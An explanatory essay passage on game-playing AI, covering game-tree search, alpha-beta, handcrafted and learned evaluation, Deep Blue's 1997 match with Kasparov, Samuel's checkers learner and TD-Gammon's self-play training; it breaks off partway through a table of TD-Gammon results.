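# Game-playing AI from Deep Blue to AlphaZero, and whether learned neural methods were a paradigm shift

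## How a program chooses a move

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching very fast and judging positions by rules that people had written. Twenty years later DeepMind's AlphaZero beat Stockfish, a champion chess program. AlphaZero had trained a neural network on games against itself, and the same algorithm also worked for Go and shogi, or Japanese chess.

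People disagree about whether the change from Deep Blue to AlphaZero was a paradigm shift, meaning that researchers replaced one shared set of methods and standards with another. They disagree partly because AlphaZero still looks ahead move by move, as Deep Blue did, and partly because programs had been learning from play since Arthur Samuel's checkers program of the 1950s. Even those who like the term use it differently. In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2020) counts two paradigm shifts after Deep Blue: a new kind of search in 2006 and neural networks in 2013.

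### The game tree

Chess and Go are games of perfect information, meaning that both players see the whole position and there are no dice or hidden cards. Such a game can be drawn as a tree with the current position as its root. Each legal move is a branch to a new position, each reply branches again, and every path ends in a win, a loss or a draw. A player who had the whole tree could play perfectly just by working backwards from the finished games to find which first moves force a win.

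The mathematician Claude Shannon described this procedure and also why nobody could carry it out. A typical chess position, wrote Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 continuations, and forty such pairs give 10¹²⁰ lines of play. A machine that checked one line every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. (That was generous to the machine. The sum comes to about 10¹⁰⁶ years.)

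A game with b legal moves per position and a length of d moves, counting each player's moves separately, has about bᵈ lines of play. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives b as about 35 and d as about 80 for chess, and 250 and 150 for Go. That makes around 10¹²³ lines for chess and 10³⁶⁰ for Go.

There are far fewer positions than lines, because different orders of moves often lead to the same position. Tic-tac-toe has 5,478 legal positions, but players could fill its nine squares in 362,880 different orders. For chess, Tromp's *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 × 10⁴⁴* bases the estimate in its title on a random sample of two million positions, each tested for legality. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions. So a dictionary with the right move for every position, which Shannon also considered, is infeasible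 too. Complete tables do exist for the very end of a chess game, when seven or fewer pieces remain on the board, and they take up 140 terabytes, according to Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*.

### Minimax and alpha-beta

A program therefore searches only part of the tree. It looks ahead some number of moves and scores each position where it stops, with higher scores better for the program. For now, we can take the scores as given.

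Minimax is the rule for carrying the numbers back up to the present position. You choose the move with the highest value and assume your opponent will choose the reply with the lowest. The value of a move is therefore the value of the position after the opponent's best reply. Suppose you have three moves, A, B and C, and the opponent has two replies to each.

| Your move | Scores after the replies | Value of the move |
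|---|---|---|
| A | 3 and 5 | 3 |
| B | 2, second reply not examined | at most 2 |
| C | 6 and 4 | 4 |

The opponent would answer A with the reply that scores 3, so A is worth 3. The first reply to B scores 2, and the opponent could choose it, so B is worth at most 2. Since A guarantees 3, you will not play B and don't need to examine its second reply. You do need to examine both replies to C. The first scores 6 and the second 4, and the opponent would choose 4. That beats 3, so you play C, with value 4.

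Alpha-beta search skips replies that cannot change the choice of move, such as B's second reply. The program would choose C whether that reply scored 100 or minus 100. The method is named after two bounds that the program updates as it searches. Alpha is the best score the program can already guarantee, and beta is the lowest score to which the opponent can already hold it. When alpha meets or exceeds beta, the program abandons the branch.

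How much work the trick saves depends on the order in which you examine the moves. In the example it saved one score out of six. If you had started with C, you would have had a score of 4 to beat, and one reply each would have been enough to reject A (3) and B (2), for a total of four scores. Starting with B would have required all six.

If the program always examines the best move first, it can skip most of the tree. It has to check every reply to its own move to show that the move is good, but it needs only one good reply to reject an alternative. The tree therefore branches fully at only about half of its levels. For a tree with w moves at every position and an even depth d, Plaat gives the minimum number of end positions as 2w^(d/2) − 1, compared with wᵈ in a full search, so a program can look twice as far ahead for roughly the same effort. With ten moves per position and a depth of six,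 the minimum is 1,999 end positions instead of a million.

A program doesn't know the best move before it searches, so it usually relies on iterative deepening. It searches one move deep, then two, then three, starting each round with the moves that came out best in the previous one. The early rounds take little time because the last is so much larger. Regan estimates that in chess these cutoffs reduce the effective number of moves per position from between 30 and 40 to about 6. Even then, the program can't search to the end of the game, since 6⁸⁰ is about 10⁶².

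### Scoring a position by hand

When the search stops at a position, an evaluation function scores that position without playing the game out. The classic version is a weighted sum. People choose features of a position that matter and give each a weight, and the program multiplies each feature's value by its weight and adds the results.

Shannon's illustration from 1950 counts a queen as 9, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1, takes off 0.5 for each weak pawn (a doubled, backward or isolated one), and adds 0.1 for each legal move. Black's features count the same way with the opposite sign. Say that White has an extra knight and Black has two extra pawns, that one of White's pawns is isolated, and that White has 30 legal moves to Black's 24. The score is

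3 − 2 − 0.5 + (0.1 × 6) = 1.1

which puts White ahead by slightly more than a pawn. Shannon described the weights 0.5 and 0.1 as no more than a rough estimate.

Later engines used the same scheme with many more terms. The features in the 2016 version of Stockfish included trapped pieces, king safety and tables of good squares for each piece. People chose all of these features but set the weights through a mix of manual and automatic tuning, as *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes. The term "handcrafted" therefore applies more fully to the features than to the weights.

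A weighted sum is quick to compute, which matters when a program scores millions of positions a second. But it doesn't account for what is about to happen. If White has just taken a queen and Black is about to take one back, the sum puts White nine points up. Shannon also saw this problem, and engines address it by continuing the search through captures and checks until the position is quiet, then applying the formula.

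A plain sum also treats its features as independent. In Shannon's formula, an extra legal move is worth 0.1 whether the enemy king is exposed or safe. If the combination matters, someone has to notice that and add it as another feature. Experts did this for chess for decades, with great success, but they never found a list of features that worked for Go. Go players try to surround territory, and nobody devised a rule that could estimate it well and fast enough, so Go programs built like chess programs stayed at amateur level.

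### Learning the score instead

Alternatively, a program can learn to estimate a position's value, which is a prediction of how the game will end. AlphaZero counts a loss as −1, a draw as 0 and a win as +1, and a position's value is an estimate of the average result from there. If the side to move would win 50% of games, draw 30% and lose 20%, the correct value is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The programmers don't specify that a knight is worth three pawns, so the program has to learn this in training if it helps to predict results.

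A neural network, a function with a great many adjustable numbers called weights, does the predicting. Its input is the position encoded as numbers, for instance as one grid for each kind of piece, with a 1 on every square where such a piece stands and a 0 elsewhere. Each unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum of these inputs and then applies a simple nonlinear function to the result, such as replacing any negative number with zero. The next layer does the same with the outputs of the first, and so on up to the last. The nonlinear function lets the worth of one feature depend on the others. Without it, all the layers together would amount to one weighted sum, and the network could express no more than a formula of Shannon's type over the same inputs.

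The weights start out random, so the first predictions are worthless, but training improves them a little at a time. Suppose the network outputs 0.2 for a position from a game that the side to move went on to win. The correct output is +1, so the squared error is 0.8² = 0.64. The training program uses calculus to work out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would reduce that error, then shifts every weight a small step in that direction. It repeats this process, called gradient descent, with more positions. After millions of them, the network should predict well even for positions it wasn't trained on.

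A network can also learn a policy, which gives each legal move a probability of being played. For the three moves above, it might give A 0.15, B 0.05 and C 0.80. Silver and colleagues explain in their 2016 paper on AlphaGo, DeepMind's first Go program to beat professionals, that value and policy both shrink the search. The program can stop early and use the predicted value, which makes the tree shallower, and it can concentrate on the moves the policy rates as likely, which makes the tree narrower. Looking ten moves ahead in Go means about 10²⁴ lines of play with all 250 options at each point, but fewer than ten million with five.

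A program that neglects a move because the policy rates it low may overlook a good one, whereas an alpha-beta cutoff provably never changes the result of the search. AlphaGo and AlphaZero reduce this risk with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores mostly promising moves but also some it has hardly tried.

### Where the examples come from

In supervised learning, each training example includes the right answer. To train a policy this way, researchers take positions from the games of strong human players and label each with the move the player made. The network learns quickly because it gets a correction at every position. But it learns to predict human moves, which is not quite the same as learning to win.

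Reinforcement learning trains a program directly to win. The program acts, receives rewards, and changes to get more of them. In a board game the reward is usually zero until the last move, then +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, or 0 for a draw. This is very little information about a whole game, and it does not show which moves were good, because both the winner and the loser may have played good and bad ones. Over a very large number of games, however, good moves appear more often on the winning side, so training can make the program more likely to play them.

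The games have to come from somewhere, and self-play is one source: the program plays itself, or earlier versions of itself. It needs no human games, it can produce as many as the hardware allows, and the opponent is always about as strong as the learner. One danger is that the program learns only how to beat its present self. To guard against this, AlphaGo's developers drew the opponent at random from a pool of earlier versions. (Minimax is also self-play of a sort, as Plaat remarks, since the program assumes an opponent who scores positions exactly as it does. But nothing in the program changes as a result, and in what follows self-play always means a source of training games.)

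### Measuring strength

To compare programs, researchers mostly use Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, who devised them for chess players. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half.

| Rating gap d | Expected score per game | Points expected from 100 games |
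|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 76 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 99.7 |

A player's expected score differs from their chance of winning because a draw counts as half a point. A player can score 76 points in 100 games with 76 wins and 24 losses, or with 52 wins and 48 draws. After each event, a player's rating rises if they scored more than the formula predicted and falls if they scored less.

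Regan gives 2200 as the usual mark of a chess master and 2500 as the requirement for a grandmaster. The highest human rating he records is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, from 2014. Engines are rated far above 3000, but the formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to everyone's rating would change no prediction. The International Chess Federation's rules describe the scale as arbitrary (FIDE, 2023). Engines today earn their ratings mostly against other engines, so a 3400 on an engine list does not translate directly into a human rating.

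Very large Elo gaps are also hard to measure. With a gap of 1,000 points, the weaker side can expect about a third of a point from 100 games, so a 100–0 score is consistent with a gap of either 1,000 or 2,000 points. Strong chess players also draw many of their games, which compresses the scale, as Silver and colleagues note in the AlphaZero paper. The same number of Elo points therefore may not represent the same amount of progress in chess as in Go.

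### Three questions for every system

A rating measures how well a program plays but doesn't show how it came to play that well. Explaining that requires knowing, for each system, what people wrote, what the program learned, and what it searched.

In the simplest version of Shannon's 1950 design, people wrote the rules, features and weights, and the program learned nothing and searched every line to a fixed depth. According to the AlphaZero paper, people also wrote the features for Meep, a chess program from 2009, but it learned the weights by self-play from a random start, without a neural network, and used them in an alpha-beta search. Meep beat international masters in 13 of 15 games. It belongs with AlphaZero if self-play marks the break between old and new methods, but with Deep Blue if neural networks do.

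## Deep Blue and the defeat of Kasparov in 1997

Deep Blue began as a one-man student project. In 1985 Feng-hsiung Hsu, at Carnegie Mellon University, started work on a chip that would generate chess moves in hardware. One of his aims, as Hsu (1999) recalls, was to see what would happen if a machine like Belle, which had reached master level in the early 1980s, ran a thousand times faster. He and his colleagues built ChipTest and then Deep Thought, which in 1988 became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in tournament play. IBM hired part of the team soon afterwards. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, the designers' own account, give these figures for the whole line:

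| Machine | First played | Chess chips | Positions per second | Groups of evaluation features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChipTest | 1986 | 1 | 50,000 to 400,000 | 1 |
| Deep Thought | 1988 | 2 to 6 | 700,000 to 2 million | 4 |
| Deep Thought 2 | 1991 | 14 to 24 | 4 to 7 million | 4 |
| Deep Blue, first version | 1996 | 216 | 50 to 100 million | 32 |
| Deep Blue, second version | 1997 | 480 | 100 to 200 million | 38 |

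The last column grew because speed had not been enough. Kasparov easily beat Deep Thought in two games in 1989. Hsu wrote in *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess* that Deep Thought was a grandmaster in tournaments but not in matches. An opponent who plays the same machine several times finds its weaknesses and keeps exploiting them.

Kasparov played Deep Blue in Philadelphia in February 1996. Deep Blue won the opening game, becoming the first computer to beat a reigning world champion under tournament conditions. The match was tied 2–2 after four games, but Kasparov won the last two to take it 4–2. The Deep Blue team decided that the search was good enough and spent most of the next fifteen months on chess knowledge. They designed a new chip, raised the number of evaluation features from about 6,400 to over 8,000, and more than doubled the number of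 chips.

### One move through the machine

The 1997 machine was an IBM RS/6000 SP, a supercomputer with 30 processors, or nodes. Each node controlled 16 chess chips, for a total of 480. Hsu describes how the nodes and chips shared a search of 12 plies, where a ply is one move by one player.

One node, the master, searched the first four plies in software. This produced about a thousand positions, which it divided among all 30 nodes, including itself. The nodes searched four plies further, also in software, reaching about a million positions. The chips then searched the last four plies from each of these and sent back scores. If a chip's search grew beyond 8,000 positions, its node could stop the search and split it into smaller ones.

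The software handled less than 1% of the positions but two thirds of the depth. This division made sense because the team could rewrite the software at any time but could not change the form of the chip's search, which was fixed in silicon. The chip's move generator was in effect a small chessboard, with a circuit for each of the 64 squares. It computed all the legal moves at once and output them one at a time, captures first, starting with low-value pieces taking high-value ones. This order roughly puts the best moves first, which alpha-beta search needs to be efficient.

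Deep Blue searched about 100 million positions per second when the position was sharp and 200 million, the figure usually quoted, when it was quiet. Over the match, it averaged 126 million per second in searches longer than a minute. Its highest sustained speed was 330 million. At the average speed, a three-minute search covers about 23 billion positions.

Together, Deep Blue's 480 chips could in theory have searched about a billion positions per second. Much of this capacity was wasted because alpha-beta search uses earlier results to decide what to skip, and chips working in parallel don't yet have each other's results. Campbell and colleagues estimated from indirect evidence that the full system was roughly 8% efficient in sharp positions and 12% efficient in quiet ones. If so, the 480 chips finished a search only about 40 to 60 times as fast as a single chip would have.

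### Looking further along forcing lines

In three minutes Deep Blue searched every line to an average depth of 12.2 plies. But a search that simply stops at a fixed depth can treat a delayed loss as an avoided one, an error programmers call the horizon effect. Suppose Black is about to lose a queen on ply 11 of a 12-ply search. If Black first gives a pointless check, White has to respond, and the loss moves to ply 13. The search stops before reaching it, so the program scores the check as if it had saved the queen.

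Quiescence search handles the simplest cases by continuing through captures until the position is quiet. At each step, the side to move may also decline to capture and accept the evaluation function's score. Deep Blue's chips also considered some checks and escapes from check. According to Hsu, in an early experiment, a program with quiescence search played as well as one without it that looked four plies deeper. Four extra plies can multiply the number of positions by a thousand, while quiescence search multiplies it by only two to four.

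Singular extensions make the program search more deeply after a singular move, which is one that is much better than every alternative, such as the only good answer to a threat. Strong players also calculate such lines very deeply, since there is little else to consider at each step. To establish that the other moves are worse, the program first searches them to a reduced depth.

Deep Blue gave each pair of a threat and a forced reply some credit, usually less than two plies' worth, and extended the line only when a side's total passed 2. If it had extended the search by two plies for every such pair, the search would never have finished. A total of 2.5 added one ply and 3.25 added two, so a single isolated check did not extend the search, but a series of threats did. Deep Blue tracked each side's credit separately, and when one side used credit, the other lost the same amount. This kept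 the search from growing out of control when both sides had forced moves.

All this made Deep Blue's search of every line about two plies shallower, but it let the machine follow some forcing lines for about 40 plies.

### The evaluation function

Deep Blue scored positions with a weighted sum, as in Shannon's design, but a much larger one. The chip recognised about 8,000 patterns, organised into 38 groups of features. Many groups were tables with an entry for every combination of circumstances, so the total was large even though nobody had to think of 8,000 separate ideas about chess.

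Take rooks on files, the columns of the board. A rook is usually stronger on a file without pawns. Deep Blue's table took into account:

- whether an enemy pawn stood on the file (2 possibilities)
- how well the enemy blocked or guarded it (4)
- whether the rook's own side had a pawn there (2)
- how many rooks stood in front of their own pawns (0, 1 or 2)
- how close the file was to the centre (4)

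That gives 2 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 192 entries for each side. A plain sum scores each feature independently, but the tables could also score combinations of features that someone had thought of. The program also scaled some values during the search. For instance, it gave king safety less weight as pieces left the board, so Deep Blue tended to trade pieces when its own king was less safe than its opponent's.

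Fully evaluating every position would have been slow even in hardware, so the chip first made a quick estimate from the major terms, such as the pieces and their squares. This took one clock cycle. The chip ran the full evaluation, which took 11 cycles, only if the estimate was close enough to matter. At realistic search depths, that happened in about 15% of positions.

Hsu admits that he knew almost nothing about chess when he designed the chip. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin worked with the team full-time from August 1996, and the team added several features in response to problems in his test games or in the 1996 match. Campbell and colleagues report that people created and tuned the large majority of the features and weights by hand.

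They also describe two automatic tools. One varied the weights of selected features in the 1996 version to find values that improved the result. If a weight never settled, the feature probably needed more context, so a person examined it. This led the team to redesign the features for mobility, king safety and rooks on files. The other tool set weights by comparison training, which adjusts them until the positions that experts chose score higher than the ones they rejected. The team applied it to the pawns that shelter the king, found that the weights it had chosen for them were systematically too low, and raised them before the 1997 match. There is some evidence that the change improved Deep Blue's play.

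The second tool was the work of Gerald Tesauro, who had already built a backgammon program that learned by self-play. He used his neural-network technology to help tune the evaluation function, as Schaeffer and Plaat (1997) reported in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*. The method only set weights, and the evaluation function used against Kasparov was still a sum of handcrafted features.

### Openings and endings

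Benjamin and three other grandmasters wrote an opening book of about 4,000 positions, each with a recommended move, and Deep Blue checked every position in overnight runs. The grandmasters favoured the kinds of position that Deep Blue played well.

The team could manage with an opening book of only four thousand positions because Deep Blue also had an "extended book", which a program compiled from 700,000 grandmaster games. The extended book gave each move a bonus or penalty according to how often grandmasters had played it, how strong they were, how recently they had played it and how the games had ended. The bonus could be worth up to half a pawn. Deep Blue then searched as usual but preferred a move with a bonus unless another was better by more than that amount. If one move's bonus was far larger than the rest, Deep Blue could play it without searching. In the second game of the 1996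 match, a configuration error left Deep Blue without its opening book, but it still followed established theory up to move 13.

For the endgame, Deep Blue had tables covering every position with five or fewer pieces, and some with six. They made no difference against Kasparov, and only the fourth game of 1997 nearly reached a position where they might have been needed.

So Deep Blue did involve some learning. Comparison training corrected some of its weights, and its opening preferences came from a statistical summary of human games. But it did not learn from its own games, so when one exposed a weakness, a person had to fix it.

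### The 1997 rematch

The rematch took place in New York from May 3 to 11, 1997, and Deep Blue won it by 3.5 to 2.5.

| Game | White | Result | Length in moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kasparov | Kasparov won | 45 |
| 2 | Deep Blue | Deep Blue won | 45 |
| 3 | Kasparov | Draw | 48 |
| 4 | Deep Blue | Draw | 56 |
| 5 | Kasparov | Draw | 49 |
| 6 | Deep Blue | Deep Blue won | 19 |

Kasparov planned to play slowly, avoid early fights and wait for Deep Blue to make positional mistakes. He wrote after the match, in his *Time* essay *IBM Owes Mankind a Rematch*, that this plan worked perfectly in the first game but in none of the later ones.

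In game 2 Kasparov chose a closed position, with the pawns locked together, because computers usually handled these badly. Deep Blue took its first nine moves from the opening book and the next eight from the extended book, without searching. Bonuses from the extended book also influenced its choice of moves 18 and 19. After that it relied only on its search and evaluation. It already had a comfortable position, and over the next twenty moves it restricted Kasparov until his pieces were crowded onto his back two rows.

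On move 37 Deep Blue could have won material by invading with its queen. Instead it played a quiet bishop move, Be4, which left Kasparov with no counterplay. He thought only a handful of the world's best players could have found it. Schaeffer and Plaat, computer-chess researchers who attended the match, attributed the choice to deeper search, which lowered the score of the queen move that Deep Blue had first ranked highest. The machine spent about 15 minutes on the decision instead of the usual three.

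This fits the time-management rules the designers describe. If the best move's score fell by 15 points or more, about a seventh of a pawn, from one round of the search to the next, the program kept searching until it found something better, finished the round or used up a third of its remaining time. The designers later used the same position to show how deep the search could go. Even a single-node version followed some lines for an estimated 29 to 39 plies.

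Kasparov resigned eight moves later, but by the next day people following on the internet had found that he could have drawn. Just before he resigned, Deep Blue had moved its king to the wrong square, which would have allowed his queen to give perpetual check. The draw was slightly beyond the machine's search. Kasparov missed it too, partly because, as he wrote, he had trusted the machine not to overlook such a thing.

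Kasparov drew games 3, 4 and 5, although he had the better position at some stage in each and missed at least one win in game 4. In game 6 he chose the Caro–Kann, an opening he rarely played, and pushed a pawn to h6 on his seventh move. Experts already knew that this move lets White give up a knight for a pawn and trap the black king in the centre. Deep Blue sacrificed the knight, reportedly following its opening book, and Kasparov resigned after 19 moves, in less than an hour.

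Schaeffer and Plaat thought Kasparov had mixed up the order of two familiar moves. He later said he had expected a computer not to make the sacrifice, because it brought no immediate gain. Programs of the time tended to misjudge it, although modern engines find it without an opening book. Deep Blue's sacrifice, the crucial move of the deciding game, probably came from human opening knowledge.

Hsu estimated Deep Blue's performance in the match at about 2875, compared with Kasparov's rating of about 2815, but warned that six games were too few to take this seriously. Schaeffer and Plaat concluded that Kasparov had played the better chess but failed to use his chances. The team's practice games provide better evidence of Deep Blue's strength. Deep Blue Jr., a single-node version, scored better than three to one against the project's own grandmasters, which put it above 2700, among the top ten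 players in the world. The full machine was presumably stronger, which makes it a plausible winner of a match against Kasparov but doesn't settle which of them would have won a longer one.

### Kasparov's suspicions

Kasparov could not understand how a machine that played Be4 could also miss a simple draw. After game 3 he publicly suggested that human players might have been making moves for Deep Blue, and he repeated the charge after game 6. The suggestion infuriated Murray Campbell, one of the machine's designers.

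Kasparov also demanded printouts of the machine's analysis, but the team refused to hand them over during the match. According to *Mind over Machine* (Hoekenga, 2007), Benjamin replied that nobody would expect a human player to reveal every variation he had considered in the middle of a match. The AI researcher Drew McDermott agreed with the team, writing in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997) that giving Kasparov the logs would have been like bugging the hotel room where he discussed strategy with his assistants. Hoekenga reports that IBM gave Kasparov the printouts the day after the match, but Schaeffer and Plaat quote him as saying later that month that he was still waiting for the complete set.

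Nobody has produced evidence of cheating, and the moves can be explained without it. Deep Blue's search was deep enough to find Be4 but not quite deep enough to find the draw. Kasparov was right that his opponent changed during the match, because the team adjusted the evaluation weights between games. But that is much like the help a human player gets from coaches overnight, and quite different from the team choosing moves during play.

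Kasparov's complaint about the conditions had more substance. IBM was both his opponent and the organiser, so it paid the officials. Schaeffer and Plaat accepted the point, but noted that this hadn't bothered him in 1996, when he won. He challenged IBM to ten more games under an independent organiser, winner take all. IBM declined and moved Deep Blue to data analysis in finance and medicine, as Keene (1997) reported in *Blue funk*. Outside researchers therefore could not test the machine further.

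### Was it brute force?

"Brute force" normally means searching every move to some depth. Shannon called programs that do this type A, and those that examine only promising moves type B. In *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue*, Seirawan, Simon and Munakata (1997) disagreed about whether the "brute force" label fit Deep Blue. Yasser Seirawan, a grandmaster who had commentated on the match, attributed the victory to "brute calculating ability". Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, and Toshinori Munakata credited most of the improvement since 1996 to chess knowledge. They estimated that after alpha-beta cutoffs each extra ply multiplied the work by only four or five. Doubling the speed would then have added about half a ply, too little to explain how differently Deep Blue played.

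That argument is suggestive, but Simon and Munakata were judging the machine from outside, and over six games the effects of better tuning might look much like those of a rattled opponent. Hsu reports something closer to an experiment from early 1997, when a hardware bug slowed a single chip to about the search speed of the fastest commercial chess program on a PC. The chip won all ten games it played against two leading commercial programs. With speed roughly equal, the difference must have come from the chess knowledge built into the chip and from which lines it extended. Hsu cautioned that it kept exploiting the same few weaknesses in its opponents, so the margin probably exaggerates its strength.

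Deep Blue's chess knowledge and computing power are hard to separate. In a software program, computing each new feature slows the search. For each position, Deep Blue's chip did work that would have taken an ordinary computer up to 40,000 instructions. A PC could have matched the chip's search speed or its evaluation, but not both.

Still, "brute force" describes part of Deep Blue's search well. The machine examined every legal line to a minimum depth, as insurance against simple errors, and most of those lines were worthless. According to Hsu, between 60% and 90% of the final positions in a 12-ply search of this kind are more than a pawn away from balance, mainly because one side has played terribly. The designers doubted the existing methods for discarding bad moves early and did not use them, though they later conceded that these methods might have helped significantly. The label leaves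 out the extensions to 40 plies and nearly everything the team worked on between the two matches.

### How AI researchers judged it

McDermott pointed out in May 1997 that Deep Blue could win a game of chess but could not recognise a chess piece, pick one up or talk about the game it had just won. An IBM employee sat at the board and moved the pieces. The machine could not easily have been adapted to another game, because the moves and features of chess were built into its circuits. Hsu thought that shogi might be next for such methods and that Go might remain "well beyond a computer's reach in the near future".

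McDermott nevertheless called Deep Blue a "little bit" intelligent. He rejected the argument that blind search can't be intelligent, because he thought any real explanation of intelligence would have to build it from unintelligent parts. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, said on television the day after the match that it had no bearing on whether computers would become intelligent like people.

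IBM denied that Deep Blue used AI. Korf (1997), in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?*, objected that alpha-beta search with a heuristic evaluation function was about as classic an AI technique as there was. He suspected that IBM was avoiding a label with a poor reputation. IBM also seemed to equate AI with imitating human thought, and by that definition its denial was correct.

Some researchers already saw the match as the end of a line of work. David Stork, a specialist in pattern recognition, wrote on IBM's website beforehand that a win would end the period in which fast hardware could solve interesting AI problems. Simon and Munakata argued that human programmers could not keep supplying the patterns that complex tasks require, and that machines would have to learn them from published games and their own analysis, with neural networks as one possible method. McDermott was less enthusiastic about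 neural networks. He wrote that AI researchers had simply added them to the toolkit, alongside game-tree search, as something that worked some of the time, although the press and some philosophers had hailed them as a "radical paradigm shift".

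## TD-Gammon and the first neural networks trained by self-play

In 1955, more than forty years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov, Arthur Samuel of IBM completed his first checkers program that could learn. He demonstrated it on television the following February. In backgammon, a neural network trained by self-play was playing nearly as well as the best human players before Deep Blue and Kasparov first met.

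### Samuel's checkers program

Samuel's checkers program searched at least three plies ahead and scored positions with a weighted sum, much like Shannon's design for chess. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel tried two ways of making it learn.

One was rote learning, in which the program stored the positions it met in play, along with the scores its search had given them. If a later three-ply search ended at a stored position whose score came from another three-ply search, the program effectively looked six plies ahead while searching only three. With about 53,000 positions stored, it played the opening very well and recognised most won and lost endings. Its middle game had barely improved, and Samuel estimated that it would need at least twenty times as many positions there.

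The other method adjusted the evaluation function. Samuel wrote a list of 38 terms, and the program chose 16 of them and set their weights. It played both sides, as two players called Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights after every move, while Beta kept its weights fixed for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta copied its weights. If Alpha lost three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero so that Alpha would try substantially different weights.

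Alpha decided which way to change the weights by comparing its score for a position with the score that a search gave it one move later. The later score drew on more of the game, so Alpha treated the difference, which Samuel called delta, as an error in the earlier one. If the score had gone up, Alpha gave more weight to the terms that had favoured it and less to the others. Samuel saw that the two scores would also agree perfectly if the program learned to count something useless, such as the squares on the board. He therefore fixed the term for having more pieces than the opponent and let the program adjust only the rest.

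The learning was erratic, but after 28 games people described the program as "a better-than-average player". Samuel found that eight to ten hours of play were enough for it to beat its programmer. In a 1967 follow-up, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, he reported great improvement but conceded that the program still could not outplay checkers masters. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, the work left a false impression that checkers was "solved", and researchers largely ignored the game for over 25 years.

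Samuel wanted the program to invent its own terms, but he found no satisfactory way to make it do so. He had also considered neural networks but decided against using them, because the ones computers could then simulate were tiny compared with an animal's nervous system.

### A network for backgammon

In backgammon, two players race their checkers in opposite directions along a track of 24 points, rolling two dice to move. A player who lands on a lone enemy checker sends it back to the start. There are 21 different rolls and about 20 legal moves for each, so each turn multiplies the number of possible continuations by around 400. A program therefore can't search deeply and has to judge positions well instead.

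Gerald Tesauro of IBM first tried supervised learning with Neurogammon, a network that learned from recorded expert games. It reached a strong intermediate level and won the 1989 Computer Olympiad. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes its successor, TD-Gammon, which learned from its own games.

In the first experiments, the input was only the number of checkers each side had at each location, encoded as just under 200 numbers. These fed a single layer of up to 40 hidden units, which makes about 8,000 weights in the largest version. The network had four outputs, one for each side winning an ordinary game and one for each side winning a "gammon", which counts double. To choose a move, the program tried every legal move for the roll, used the network to score the resulting positions and played the best one. It did not look further ahead. The same network played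 both sides.

"TD" stands for temporal difference, the difference between two successive predictions. The prediction after a move is closer to the end of the game than the one before it, so it should be slightly better informed, and training nudges the earlier prediction towards it. This is Samuel's delta again, in a general form that the computer scientist Richard Sutton worked out in the 1980s. After each move the weights w change by

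Δw = α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) × (∇Yₜ + λ∇Yₜ₋₁ + λ²∇Yₜ₋₂ + …)

Here Yₜ is the prediction at move t, and α is a small number that sets the step size. The gradient ∇Yₜ gives the rate at which the prediction changes as each weight increases. λ, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much of the correction reaches earlier positions.

Suppose the network gives White a 0.50 chance of winning, and after the next move it gives 0.60, so the error is 0.10. With λ = 0 and α = 0.4, a single weight with a gradient of 0.5 increases by 0.4 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.02. That raises the earlier prediction by about 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, from 0.50 to 0.51, a tenth of the way to 0.60. In the real network, thousands of weights change at once.

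With a larger λ, the same error also corrects older predictions. Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver report in *TDLeaf(lambda)* that backgammon programmers commonly use a λ of about 0.7. At that value, the gradient from one move earlier has 70% weight and the gradient from two moves earlier has 49%.

When the game ends, the actual result replaces the next prediction. If White wins from a position that the network had rated at 0.90, the error is again 0.10. Over many games, the results affect the predictions for final positions first, then those for earlier positions, back towards the opening. The results also serve the same purpose as Samuel's fixed term, since a network that gave weight to something useless would keep predicting them wrongly.

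### From random play to the world's best

The network's weights started out random, so its early play was random too, and games lasted hundreds or even thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in a normal game. Within a few thousand games, it had learned to hit blots and avoid leaving its own, ideas that a weighted sum of the inputs can express. It took tens of thousands of games to learn concepts that depend on context, such as the value of holding the 7 point, which is a useful block early on but a liability once the other checkers are home.

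Larger networks needed more games: about 50,000 with 10 hidden units, 100,000 with 20 and 200,000 with 40. The largest played about as well as Neurogammon, even though Neurogammon had both expert games and handcrafted features. In *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* (1992), Tesauro reported that the self-taught networks surpassed comparable ones trained on a massive set of expert data. Some hidden units had come to resemble features a programmer might have written, a result Samuel had wanted but could not achieve.

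In the famous versions, from 1.0 on, however, Tesauro added Neurogammon's handcrafted features to the raw board input. They included whether a player had a prime (a wall of consecutive blocked points), how likely a lone checker was to be hit, and how likely a checker was to escape from behind the opponent's barrier. For decisions about doubling the stakes, the program fed the network's predictions into a formula from the 1970s. Version 2.0 had much more training and searched two plies, considering the opponent's possible rolls and replies.

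| Version | Search | Opponents | Games | Net points | Points per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | 1 ply | Bill Robertie, Paul Magriel, Malcolm Davis | 51 | −13 | −0.25 |
| 2.0 (1992) | 2 plies | Top players at the World Cup of Backgammon | 38 | −7 | −0.18 |
| 2.1 (by 1995) | 2 plies | Bill Robertie | 40 | −1 | −0.03 |

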